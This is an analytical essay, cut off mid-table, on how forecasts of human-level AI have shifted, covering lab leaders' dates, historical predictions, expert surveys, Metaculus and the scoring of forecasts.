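Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, later adopted a much harder milestone than the one he described in 2023. Asked about "human level" AI in a podcast interview that year, he said it depended on the threshold. A model that seemed like a generally well-educated person after an hour's conversation might be two or three years away, in 2025 or 2026. His later milestone was "powerful AI". Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* quotes the definition. The system must be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, do anything a person can do through a computer, and work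 alone for days or weeks. Its developers must also be able to run millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. In March 2025 Anthropic expected this in late 2026 or early 2027. Treating both as forecasts of "human-level AI" makes the date appear to slip, even though a chatbot could have met the 2023 standard on time.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, provides the opposite case. In *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs*, Kantrowitz (2026) recalls Altman saying in late 2025 that AGI was under-defined, and wishing everybody could agree that it had "whooshed by" so they could move on to superintelligence. Agreeing to that would have put the arrival of AGI in the past without any improvement to AI systems. Hassabis rejected the idea and told Kantrowitz that AGI should not become a marketing term for commercial gain.

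Complaints about moved goalposts come from both sides. A participant in the LessWrong thread held that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had been an AGI all along, because generality is easier to achieve than human-level ability and people had wrongly treated the two as the same. On that reading, the critics made the definition stricter. The remedy is to apply the old definition to the new date. If the forecaster never gave a definition, the old and new dates should not go into the same series.

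### Hassabis: from five to ten years to two to three

Hassabis's dates are the hardest to put in order. In May 2023 he said that human-level AI might be only a few years off (Bove, 2023, *CEO of Google's DeepMind says we could be 'just a few years'*). In Axios' *Transformative AI is coming, and so are the risks* (2025), he said five to ten years, and guessed that AGI would need one or two more breakthroughs as large as AlphaGo or the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

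At Davos in January 2026, he gave two answers in one week. In a session published by the World Economic Forum, the editor of The Economist reminded him that a year earlier he had given a 50% chance by the end of the decade, and he said he was on "the same kind of timeline". He told Kantrowitz five to ten years, which means 2031 at the earliest and does not fit with an even chance by 2030. Different definitions may explain part of the gap, because the question on stage was about cognitive abilities and his answer to Kantrowitz added physical ones.

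In October 2026 Demis Hassabis, by then chief scientist of Google's parent company and chair of DeepMind, said AGI was two to three years away. He said this in a Wall Street Journal profile, which Mint also published as *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*. The AI Corner's *Demis Hassabis Says AGI Arrives in 2 to 5 Years* gives another figure from an interview with the news site Semafor.

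| Statement made | What he said | Calendar dates | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 50% by the end of the decade | by 2030 | World Economic Forum |
| December 2025 | five to ten years | late 2030 to late 2035 | Axios |
| January 2026 | no real change since early 2025 | by 2030 | World Economic Forum |
| January 2026 | five to ten years | 2031 to 2036 | Kantrowitz |
| May 2026 | 2030, plus or minus a year | 2029 to 2031 | McDowell |
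| Mid-2026 | two to five years | 2028 to 2031 | The AI Corner |
| October 2026 | two to three years | late 2028 to late 2029 | Mint |

The size of the change depends on the starting point. Measured between the midpoints of the December and October ranges, his date came about four years nearer. But according to the profile, earlier in 2026 he had thought "three to five years", which makes the change about one year. Free Press Journal (2026) noted that outlets disagreed about his earlier figures and called the exact trajectory disputed. In every version the date came nearer during 2026, but none supports an exact number of years.

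At Stanford he gave as reasons that AI agents had become useful in people's work and that several developments had come sooner than he expected. But in December he had said that breakthroughs were still missing, and in January that they might include continuous learning and better memory. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) reports that in April he still listed both as unsolved. He may have concluded that AGI doesn't need them, or that they are close. Until he explains which, readers can't tell whether the obstacles he named ever affected his date.

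### Legg: the same year since 1999

Shane Legg, who founded DeepMind with Hassabis and others, is known for keeping the same forecast date for human-level AI. He told TIME that he first predicted 2028 more than two decades ago. Al Fin's *Another Prediction for Human-Level AI* (2009) records the first full version of his forecast, which put human-level AI around 2025 to 2028, with a 90% chance of it arriving between 2018 and 2036. In a 2011 interview, Legg again gave a 50% chance by 2028.

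A forecast can change even when its headline year stays the same. Legg had earlier described his forecast as a log-normal curve, a lopsided bell with a long late tail, with a mean of 2028. In the 2011 interview, 2028 was the median. The tail had also grown, since he now gave a 90% chance only by 2050.

A forecast date should also move later as time passes without the predicted event. A log-normal curve that starts in 2010 with a mode of 2025 and a mean of 2028 has a median of about mid-2027. After 16 years without human-level AI, that median should have moved to about the end of 2030. Yet in December 2025, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*, Legg still gave minimal AGI a 50% chance by 2028.

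But the milestone was now "minimal AGI", an agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. Full AGI, which includes exceptional feats such as new scientific theories, would follow three to six years later, in about 2031 to 2034. If "human-level" used to mean an ordinary person, Legg has kept the same date for 27 years, and good news has offset the delay that waiting alone would have added to his forecast. If it meant everything people can do, the date has slipped by three to six years, and waiting alone would explain more than half of that. Legg called "human level" a rather vague term in 2011, so his old statements don't show which he meant.

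Legg's recent record is easier to check. He has proposed a test for minimal AGI, in which a system passes every typical human task and teams with full access to it search for months without finding a weak point. CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports* says that in September 2026 he was still "comfortable" with 50% by 2028. Executives at Nvidia and OpenAI had recently claimed that AGI was already here, but he called the claim premature, even though agreeing would have made him right more than a year early. Digg's *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026) reports that in November he raised the chance to over 50%, with 65% as a provisional figure. This is a real revision, because the milestone has the same name, the deadline is no later, and two more months without AGI should have lowered the number slightly. With a constant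 hazard rate, 65% before 2028 implies a median of about August 2027.

### Amodei: one to two years, twice

At Davos in January 2026, the editor of The Economist asked Amodei whether he stood by his forecast of 2026 or 2027 for a model at the level of a Nobel laureate across many fields. He said he didn't think it would "turn out to be that far off", and that the model might take a few years but hardly longer. That month he wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that powerful AI could be as little as one to two years away, but could be considerably further out. In June he wrote that powerful AI was likely if the trend linking computing power to ability held for "only a year or two longer".

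The start of the window moved from 2027 to mid-2027, a shift of five months over five months. In the 15 months after Anthropic's statement of March 2025, the middle of the window moved about 11 months later. The passage of time alone would explain shifts of this size.

The wording of the forecast changed more than its dates did. In March 2025 Anthropic wrote "we expect", in January 2026 Amodei wrote "could be", and in June the forecast depended on a trend continuing. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes a bolder line from the January essay, that if progress stays exponential the wait "cannot possibly be more than a few years". Amodei attached no probability to any of these forecasts, so nobody can say how much the changes in wording matter. Redwood Research read some of his and Anthropic's statements as suggesting a chance above 50% and others as suggesting one closer to 25%, and assumed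 50% for the sake of argument.

Greenblatt, who wrote that analysis in autumn 2025, specified what would count as failure, which Anthropic had not done. The forecast fails if, at the start of July 2027, AI clearly can't automate AI research, most scientific research that people do remotely, or the great majority of remote office jobs. He put the chance of the forecast coming true by early 2027 at about 6%. He also worked out what should happen earlier if the forecast is right, including research engineers working about five times as fast by September 2026. Anthropic's employees have since reported even larger gains, though only in the informal polls that METR distrusted. Because he published these conditions, it will be hard to redefine either a miss or a success in July 2027.

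### Musk: about a year away

Elon Musk told The New York Times in July 2020 that AI would be vastly smarter than humans in less than five years. In May 2022 he posted that he would be surprised if there were no AGI by 2029. In April 2024, while his company xAI was raising money, he told Nicolai Tangen, who runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, that AI smarter than the smartest human would probably come the next year, and within two years. At Davos in January 2026 he said it might come by the end of that year and would come no later than 2027.

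Between the last two statements, his earliest date moved a year later in 21 months. This is again less than the shift we would expect from someone with a constant hazard rate, whose date would move later by the full 21 months. But his confidence is a problem, because "no later than next year" leaves almost no room for error, and someone who means it should not need to say it again two years later.

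### Four questions for a forecaster's record

- Did the forecaster fix the criteria for the milestone beforehand?
- Did good and bad news of similar weight move the forecast by similar amounts?
- Did the forecaster name the reason for a delay before needing it?
- Did the forecaster bet, or record probabilities?

Lifland passes these checks. The Automated Coder has a written definition, and the forecasts from January to August 2026 all refer to it, although the condition about slowdowns changed in August. Lifland has moved the dates both ways in response to news, later in July 2025 and much earlier in November 2026. It is harder to say whether the changes were the right size, and Zvi would say Lifland took too long to respond to the good news. Lifland's record on the third question is unusually good. The forecast Lifland made in April 2025 already allowed for errors in the *AI 2027* model,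 two months before titotal published a list of them. Lifland also records 10%, 50% and 90% dates.

Musk's forecasts fail all four checks. He described AI "smarter than the smartest human" but gave no test for whether it had arrived. His date moved from 2025 to 2029, back to 2025 and then to 2026, and he didn't tie any of these changes to specific news. When the end of 2025 passed, he named the end of 2026 without addressing the earlier forecast. He gave no probability in any of the four statements. After the 2022 post, Marcus offered to bet $100,000 against AGI by 2029, but Musk did not accept. Marcus had listed five tests to settle the bet, including following the plot of a film and cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen.

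## What past predicted dates show

People have predicted dates for human-level AI since the field began, and the oldest of those dates passed decades ago. Critics of today's forecasters often cite these predictions. Some of the best-known ones have changed in the retelling, so the originals need checking for who made them and what they expected machines to do.

### Simon, Minsky and the Dartmouth summer

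Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI, made the clearest early prediction. In his 1965 book *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management*, he wrote that machines would be capable within twenty years, or by 1985, "of doing any work a man can do". This milestone was close to HLMI but didn't require machines to be cheaper than people. Simon was predicting what machines would be able to do, so slow adoption can't explain why the prediction failed.

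Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at MIT, supposedly set an even nearer date. In a November 1970 article for *Life* magazine, the journalist Brad Darrach quoted him as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being in three to eight years. It would be able to read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics and tell a joke. Minsky later insisted that the magazine had misquoted him, according to Pamela McCorduck's history of AI, *Machines Who Think*. Minsky's 1967 textbook, *Computation*, is a safer source. In it, he predicted that the problem of creating AI would be largely solved within a generation, which puts the date in the 1990s. That prediction also failed, although a generation is too vague a period to say in which year.

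Both men were wrong, but a forecaster can miss a date without ever having pushed it back. If the *Life* quotation is accurate, Minsky moved his date about two decades closer between 1967 and 1970.

The aims of the 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College have also been exaggerated. The workshop's proposal said that a carefully chosen group could make "a significant advance" on one or more problems from a list that included getting machines to use language and to improve themselves. ABC Money's *The AGI Timeline* (2026) says the participants believed they could solve machine intelligence in a single summer.

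Even that was far too hopeful. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) calls the proposal wildly inaccurate, but adds that it would have seemed the most reliable estimate available at the time, because the people who wrote it knew more about the subject than anyone else. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who attacked the field's ambitions in the 1960s, had far weaker credentials but turned out to be much closer to the truth.

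Nilsson pointed out that memories of such failures made AI researchers careful to seem respectable. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) adds that after the "AI winters", periods when enthusiasm for the field collapsed, futurists still speculated from abstract frameworks while academics avoided it. A collection of published predictions from later decades will therefore overrepresent futurists relative to cautious academics.

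### Ninety-five dated predictions

*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) contains the best-known collection of past AI predictions. Two researchers at the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit concerned with advanced AI, had searched the literature from 1950 onwards and found 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities.

The dates came in many forms, so Armstrong reduced each to a single year. He used the midpoint of a range, rounded down, the year to which a predictor gave a 50% chance, or the median date from a group of experts. Some people had predicted only AI weaker than human level or superintelligent AI. Armstrong used their dates unchanged because there were about as many of one kind as of the other.

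Some of this coding was guesswork. "Within thirty years" might be a deadline or a range that starts immediately, and Armstrong decided which by reading extracts from the original. Simon's "within twenty years" becomes 1985 if it is a deadline and 1975 if it is a range. Minsky's prediction of three to eight years, in *Life*, also becomes 1975. So a coder could give both men the same date, although Simon's deadline was seven years later than Minsky's.

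Gaps of fifty years were common among the 95 predicted dates. Even so, 34 of them (36%) fell 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Armstrong and Sotala suspected that people prefer this distance because it is exciting but safe, though they called the cluster only weak evidence of such a preference.

Armstrong and Sotala also looked at the 15 predictions that had already failed, most of them made before the AI winter of the 1980s and 1990s. These had put human-level AI about as many years ahead as the other predictions did, and from this they concluded that recent predictions might well suffer from the same errors. The similarity is weak evidence for that, because a prediction made in 2010 for 2030 could still be right, even though it has the same 20-year horizon as a failed one made in 1960 for 1980.

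Armstrong and Sotala had a better reason for doubting the dates. Psychologists have found that experts judge well when they repeat the same kind of task and quickly learn whether they were right. Someone predicting the first human-level AI gets no such feedback. Many predictors also reasoned that AI would arrive once computers matched some property of the brain, such as its number of operations per second. They were treating AI as a matter of steady work, which people can forecast fairly well. If AI also needs new ideas, the date is much harder to predict, and these predictors seldom explained why it wouldn't need them.

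### Do people predict AI just before they die?

In 2007 Kevin Kelly, an editor at *Wired*, proposed the Maes-Garreau law, which he named after Pattie Maes of MIT and the writer Joel Garreau. It holds that people expect a wonderful technology to arrive near the end of their lives, in time to save them from death. If so, the date a person predicts for AI would depend mainly on that person's age.

Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the predictor's life expectancy for 55 of the predictions. They subtracted the expected year of death from the predicted year of AI, so the law implies differences close to zero. Only 12 of the 55, or 22%, were within five years of zero, and Armstrong and Sotala rejected the law.

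Some of those 12 may be coincidences. A 60-year-old who expects to live to 80, and who predicts AI in 20 years because everyone else does, will fit the law without having thought about death. The test doesn't rule out the looser claim that people like to predict AI within their lifetimes, because a 30-year-old who says "in 20 years" fits that claim but names a date decades before their expected death.

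### The spreadsheet error

The most quoted finding of the 2012 study was that experts' predictions looked just like non-experts'. Of 62 expert predictions, 21 put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of 33 non-expert predictions. Armstrong and Sotala inferred that no one was an expert at predicting AI dates.

Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published spreadsheet had no column separating experts from non-experts. It did have columns recording how each person had arrived at the prediction, for example by a model or a philosophical argument. One of these, "expert authority", seems to have meant that the person relied on an expert's unexplained judgement, either their own or someone else's. Exactly 62 predictions had that label and 33 did not. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had misread the column.

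The expert and non-expert labels are unreliable. Five people, including the roboticist Rodney Brooks and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, appeared in both groups. Marcus Hutter, who works on the theory of AI, was labeled a non-expert, while Darrach, the journalist who wrote the *Life* article, was labeled an expert.

Grace did not have time to classify all the predictors properly and repeat the analysis, but Armstrong supplied a rough recount that sorted them by occupation.

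| Group | Predicted AI 10–25 years ahead | Predicted AI more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |
| All groups | 36% | 22% |

Armstrong warned that the data were extremely sparse. As far as they go, they contradict the original finding, because the groups' predictions differ a good deal. People who worked on AGI made predictions much like those of futurists, and outsiders were far more pessimistic than either group.

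So the comparison between experts and non-experts no longer holds, and neither does the claim that expertise adds nothing. The spread of the dates and the test of the Maes-Garreau law still hold because neither used the column. The cluster also remains in the full set of 95, however one labels the people, though its range differs slightly in the recount and it is weak among ordinary AI researchers. Readers may still find the old claim in later work, since Armstrong and colleagues repeated it in 2014, two years before the correction, and people still cite both papers.

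### A cluster is not a postponement

ABC Money repeats an old joke that AI was "always twenty years away, no matter when you asked". The 2012 study seems to confirm this for forecasters as a group, but it did not track whether individuals changed their predictions over time.

A crowd's predicted date can recede without anyone changing their mind, as when optimists keep joining a field. If ten people each predict human-level AI in 20 years, the first in 1960 and another every five years, their dates run from 1980 to 2025. On a graph, these look like one date that receded by 45 years.

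Someone who never moves a date can still add to the cluster. Kurzweil has long said that by 2029 a computer will pass the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. That date was 25 years away in 2004 and 16 years away in 2013, so his prediction would have fallen within the range if someone had recorded it at any point in that period.

A test for postponement would put in order the dates given by each person who appears in the database several times. Armstrong and Sotala pooled the predictions instead, because they were asking whether the dates were reliable. The cluster they found suggests that people choose a comfortable distance when they first name a date, but it doesn't show what those people do as the date approaches.

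### The AI Impacts surveys

Published predictions come from people who chose to publish them. Surveys partly avoid this selection bias by asking a defined group, including people who would never have volunteered a date. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), an early survey, found that the median respondent gave high-level machine intelligence an even chance of arriving around 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance of arriving by 2075. A short version of the results appeared in 2014.

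AI Impacts, Katja Grace's research project, has since run four surveys of people who publish at leading AI conferences and journals. The respondent numbers in the table come from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, and the predicted dates for the first three surveys come from Grace and colleagues. The predicted dates for the fourth come from *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio.

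| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI by | Years ahead | 50% chance of full automation of labour by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 | more than 60 years after HLMI |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 38 | 2164 |
| Autumn 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 |

If human-level AI had stayed a fixed distance away, the last survey would have put HLMI at about 2069, but its date was 27 years earlier. Forecasts have put HLMI fewer years away in each successive survey, including the second, when the date barely moved. With a constant hazard rate, six years without HLMI should have pushed the date from 2061 to 2067, so the 2022 survey's date of 2060 already reflected news that brought the forecast forward by about seven years. The one-year difference between 2061 and 2060 is not meaningful by itself, because small changes to AI Impacts' code and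 data cleaning moved the 2022 date from 2059, as first reported, to 2060.

The jump of 13 years between 2022 and 2023 is harder to interpret. ChatGPT and GPT-4 had come out in between. AI Impacts had also widened its invitations from two venues to six, although Grace and colleagues found that this made no notable difference to opinions. A change in the mix of question wordings can't explain the jump either, because even the half of 2023 respondents who got a wording that reliably produces later dates put HLMI nearer than the combined 2022 forecast had. Still, the forecasts for 32 specific tasks moved only one year earlier on average. Perhaps respondents had learned something about general ability that hardly affected any particular task, or a year of excited news may have changed the mood more than the evidence had changed.

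Between 2016 and 2023, the 50% date for full automation of labour moved earlier, but the 10% date moved later. Respondents had become more confident that full automation would happen within the next century or so, and by 2023 several of the earliest years in which it might have happened had passed without it.

AI Impacts collected the answers to the fourth survey in December 2024 and published them in September 2026, so the 2042 date reflects opinion before the delays of 2025 and the much nearer dates predicted in 2026.

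### Who answers

AI Impacts sent the fourth survey to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%, compared with 15% in 2023. It then removed replies from people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580. In its *FAQ*, AI Impacts defends these response rates as normal for a survey of this size. It also notes that the invitation describes the topic only as the future of AI progress, so that people with strong opinions have less reason to volunteer.

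*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that optimists may be more likely to become AI researchers in the first place, a bias that response rates cannot reveal. The known imbalances in AI Impacts' sample, however, probably made its dates somewhat later than a balanced sample of the field would have given. In 2023, people who had taken their first degree in Asia were only 84% as likely to reply as the average researcher, and those who did reply expected HLMI 11 years earlier than other respondents. Portfolio adds that staff at the leading AI companies, who also tend to expect AI sooner, are probably under-represented because their employers now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts draws its names.

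A much smaller poll gives a rough idea of more recent opinion. The news site Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers in the first nine days of October 2026, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. The poll defined AGI as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. About 22% said it already existed, 24% expected it within two years and 19% in three to five years, so the middle respondent expected it in about three years. Yet 52% thought it would take a fundamental breakthrough. This AGI is an easier milestone than HLMI because it doesn't include physical work or a condition on cost, so the poll can't be a fifth entry in the table.

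### How wording and calculation change the date

Each respondent to an AI Impacts survey gives three pairs of numbers, for example a 10% chance within five years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. AI Impacts fits a smooth curve to each respondent's three points, averages the curves, and reports the year in which the average reaches 50% as the survey date. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) changes these steps one at a time, using the answers from 2023.

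The choice of curve hardly affects the combined forecast. AI Impacts used gamma distributions, which have only two adjustable numbers and so usually can't pass through all three of a respondent's points. Some of the fits were very poor. For example, one respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. When Adamczewski replaced these with flexible curves that match every answer exactly, the combined forecast barely changed.

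What does matter is how one combines the curves and which question one asks.

| Treatment of the 2023 answers | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, average of the curves | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Full automation of labour, average of the curves | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions together, median of the curves | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

Adamczewski's rerun gave 2110 for the middle date of full automation, close to the 2116 that Grace and colleagues had published. The year 2843 comes from averaging, because a large minority of respondents gave full automation almost no chance even in the distant future, which keeps the average below 80% for centuries. The average also exaggerates the early chances. Most respondents thought full automation by 2040 very unlikely, but the few who thought it likely account for most of the average. The median does not depend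 on how extreme the outlying answers are. Adamczewski preferred it for convenience and had very low confidence that it was an improvement.

Combining the answers to the two questions gives a date of 2073 instead of the familiar 2047. Adamczewski treats them as two wordings of one question, but respondents may have read them differently. For instance, they may have considered physical work only when the survey mentioned occupations. The gap between the two answers narrowed from 104 years in 2022 to 56 in the latest survey.

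Other writers mostly leave out the later date. Adamczewski checked 20 works that cited the 2023 survey and found seven that quoted at least one of the two dates. Six gave only the HLMI date, one gave both, and none gave only the date for full automation.

The respondents also disagree widely, which a single year doesn't show. By Adamczewski's method, a quarter of them gave less than a 1% chance that machines would be able to do all tasks or occupations by 2048, and another quarter gave more than 60%. When opinion is this divided, a date can shift by years because a different sample of people replied, even if nobody has changed their mind.

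### The Metaculus question

The group of people forecasting Metaculus's general AI question also changes, but they can update their predictions at any time, so the combined forecast shows changes in opinion between surveys.

| Date of forecast | Median date for general AI |
|---|---|
| 2020 | about 2070 |
| 31 October 2022 | 2040 |
| January 2025 | July 2031 |
| February 2025 | April 2030 |
| January 2026 | November 2033 |
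| March 2026 | about November 2033 |

The first entry is converted from "50 years away", the 2022 entry comes from *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023), and the last comes from ABC Money. The predicted date moved about 30 years earlier in a little over two years, before the public had seen ChatGPT. By January 2025, after the releases of ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 four months later, it had moved about nine years earlier still. The slip of 28 months during 2025 undid only a small part of this, and the passage of time can explain much of it. Someone who began following the question in 2025 would see a receding date, even though the forecast has fallen from 50 years away in 2020 to under eight.

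Metaculus also has a question on "weak" AGI, an easier milestone, and confusing the two questions can make a forecast seem to have slipped when it hasn't. On October 31, 2022, the forecast for weak AGI was 2028, 12 years earlier than the one for general AI. A reader who compared that weak AGI date with the January 2026 date for general AI would see a slip of five years, even though the general AI forecast had moved more than six years earlier.

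Old forecasts can also be reported as new. ABC Money says that in January 2026 Samotsvety, a group of experienced forecasters, gave AGI a 50% chance by 2041. That would make the group far more sceptical than most forecasters at the time. But Hadshar lists Samotsvety's January 2023 forecast as 31% by 2030 and 63% by 2050, and a straight line between those figures reaches 50% in late 2041. ABC Money seems to have printed a three-year-old forecast, so the main reason to trust its Metaculus figure is that it agrees with the January value.

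### Superforecasters and experts in 2022

The 2012 study's comparison of experts with other people relied on a column of data that did not separate the two groups. Ten years later, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with groups chosen beforehand, recruiting 89 experts and 80 superforecasters. Superforecasters are people who had proved unusually accurate in earlier contests, mostly on political and economic questions a year or so ahead. For four months, the participants forecast long-term risks, argued in teams and wrote down their reasons.

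One question was when a single AI system would pass four tests. Three were much like those in the Metaculus question. For the fourth, the system had to learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from no more than 100 hours of play, rather than assemble a model car.

| Group | Forecasters | Median date | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 32–34 | 2060 | 2035–2120 |
| All experts | 23–24 | 2046 | 2029–2097 |
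| AI experts only | 9 | 2046 | 2029–2100 |

The superforecasters' median date was 14 years later than the experts'. Most of the experts specialised in other dangers, such as nuclear war or engineered diseases, but the nine who worked on AI had the same median as the experts overall. Forecasting ended on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out.

Metaculus's date of 2040 is from the same day. Its question was harder, according to Hadshar, yet its users gave a date 20 years earlier than the superforecasters'. The difference must come from the people and how they worked. The tournament's organizers could not wait until 2060 to reward accuracy, so for distant questions they scored participants partly on how well they predicted one another's forecasts. That rewards careful thought about what a reasonable person would conclude, but it may also reward staying close to the group. As participants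 argued during the tournament, the spread of the superforecasters' dates shrank by 38%, while the spread among the nine AI experts grew by 35%.

The superforecasters' date depended heavily on the wording, as the researchers' dates had in the surveys. Their median date for a system that passes the four tests was 2060. But when a follow-up questionnaire defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or that changes the economy as profoundly, the median superforecaster gave it a 13% chance by 2070. The experts gave 25%. Some answers were hard to reconcile even within the questionnaire. About 26% of the superforecasters thought AGI at least as likely as not by 2070, but 38% agreed that it would arise within 50 years, a deadline only two years later.

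## Scoring forecasters on questions already settled

The experts and superforecasters who forecast AGI for 2046 or 2060 in the 2022 tournament also answered questions about nearer events, such as when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and some of those questions have now resolved. AI Impacts asked its survey respondents about laundry and school essays as well as HLMI, and *AI 2027* predicted test scores and revenues for 2025. Readers can score all of these forecasts before anyone can score the AGI dates. It is harder to say how much the scores should change anyone's trust in an AGI date.

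### Scoring a probability and an interval

The usual measure for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score. It is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25, and someone who picks probabilities at random scores about 0.33.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, written with the AI Futures Project, supplies a real case. Around the start of 2025, 421 people forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of the danger from its models. The median answers were 60% for cybersecurity, 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and 65% for the models' ability to act on their own. OpenAI raised all three, so the score is

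[(0.60 − 1)² + (0.30 − 1)² + (0.65 − 1)²] / 3 = (0.16 + 0.49 + 0.1225) / 3 ≈ 0.26

That is slightly worse than answering 50% every time. If OpenAI had not changed the weapons rating, the same three forecasts would have scored 0.12, so a score based on so few questions depends heavily on luck.

Squaring the error gives forecasters a reason to state what they believe. Someone who believes an event has a 70% chance but states a probability of *q* expects a score of 0.7(1 − *q*)² + 0.3*q*², which is lowest when *q* is 0.7. Stating 70% gives an expected score of 0.21, while stating 100% gives 0.30.

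Forecasters often predict a date or quantity with a 90% interval, which should contain the answer nine times in ten. Counting only hits would favour very wide intervals, so a stricter rule adds the interval's width to a penalty for missing, and lower scores are better. For a 90% interval, the penalty is 20 times the distance from the answer to the nearest end of the interval. An interval from 2027 to 2035 scores 8 points if the milestone arrives within it and 28 if it arrives in 2026.

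### The survey milestones

AI Impacts' 2016 survey asked researchers when AI would be able to do 32 narrow tasks. Scott Alexander graded their answers in his 2023 *Asterisk* essay, *Through a Glass Darkly*. By his count, their median dates were too early for six tasks and too late for six. Only one result fell outside their 90% intervals. They had been sure that AI would beat people at the video game *Angry Birds* by then, and it had not. Their date for AI writing a high-school history essay was 2023, which Alexander judged exactly right.

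Levermore (2023), of the research group Rethink Priorities, gave the same experts a Brier score of 0.21. He judged that AI had achieved ten of the 32 tasks and that the experts had expected about nine. He also tested whether their dates were generally too early or too late. Multiplying all their predicted waits by 1.5 worsened the score to 0.27, and dividing them by 1.5 worsened it to 0.29, so the experts had the overall pace about right.

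A score of 0.21 is less impressive than it sounds, because someone who knew only that ten of the 32 tasks would happen could have given each a 31% chance and scored about the same (0.31 × 0.69). The experts did well to guess the total, and they also had some idea of the order, since assigning their dates to the tasks at random gave a worse score of 0.31. Levermore's method made their forecasts look somewhat less accurate, because he rounded most probabilities down to the nearest figure they had stated. The grading is also partly subjective. He did not accept the history essay that Alexander counted as a success, and he thought the true number of completed tasks could be anywhere from seven to 15.

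When AI Impacts repeated the questions in 2022, the answers were much less accurate. AI completed nine tasks before the experts' median dates and none on or after them, and eight of the nine fell outside the 90% intervals. ChatGPT came out three months after the survey closed and completed five tasks that the experts had put four to ten years away. The experts also gave future dates for things AI had already done. A program had beaten a World Series of Poker champion in 2019, but the 2022 median for playing at that level was 2027. The order in which the experts expected AI to complete the tasks had almost no relation to the actual order, with a correlation of 0.1 to 0.2.

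Alexander suspects that respondents chose a number of years that sounded reasonable. "Six years away" means "hard but not impossible" in both 2016 and 2022, and the 2016 panel may have been lucky that AI arrived on that schedule. Between the two surveys, the forecast date for the typical task moved three years later, which he places halfway between sticking to the same year and always naming the same number of years away. But an honest median forecast also moves later as time passes without the event, by half a year to a year per year in the simpler cases, so a three-year shift over six years is not a fault for a task AI still hasn't done. The shift is harder to excuse for poker, where the forecast date moved eight years later even though AI had already won.

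### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had resolved. Both groups, especially the superforecasters, had expected much slower AI progress than occurred.

| What happened | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
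| Score reached on MMLU, an exam in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

These forecasters overestimated progress in some technologies, so they were not simply doubtful about technology. They expected machines to remove 0.32 to 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air each year by 2024, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. They also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be far cheaper than it was.

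Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But the typical individual did not beat two mechanical rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The group medians were much more accurate than individuals but still did not beat the trend rule. Many of the questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events, which favours such rules.

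*Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* reports that forecasters in an older contest also underestimated progress on benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing AI models. They overestimated growth in computing power and, to a lesser extent, economic measures.

### Todd's review of 2025 and 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of AI scientists, economists, industry figures and superforecasters. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) scored some of the panel's forecasts along with his own. Todd founded 80,000 Hours, argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, and joined the panel that August. He now thinks he expected too little progress.

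| Measure | Forecaster | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard problems with checkable answers | Todd | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
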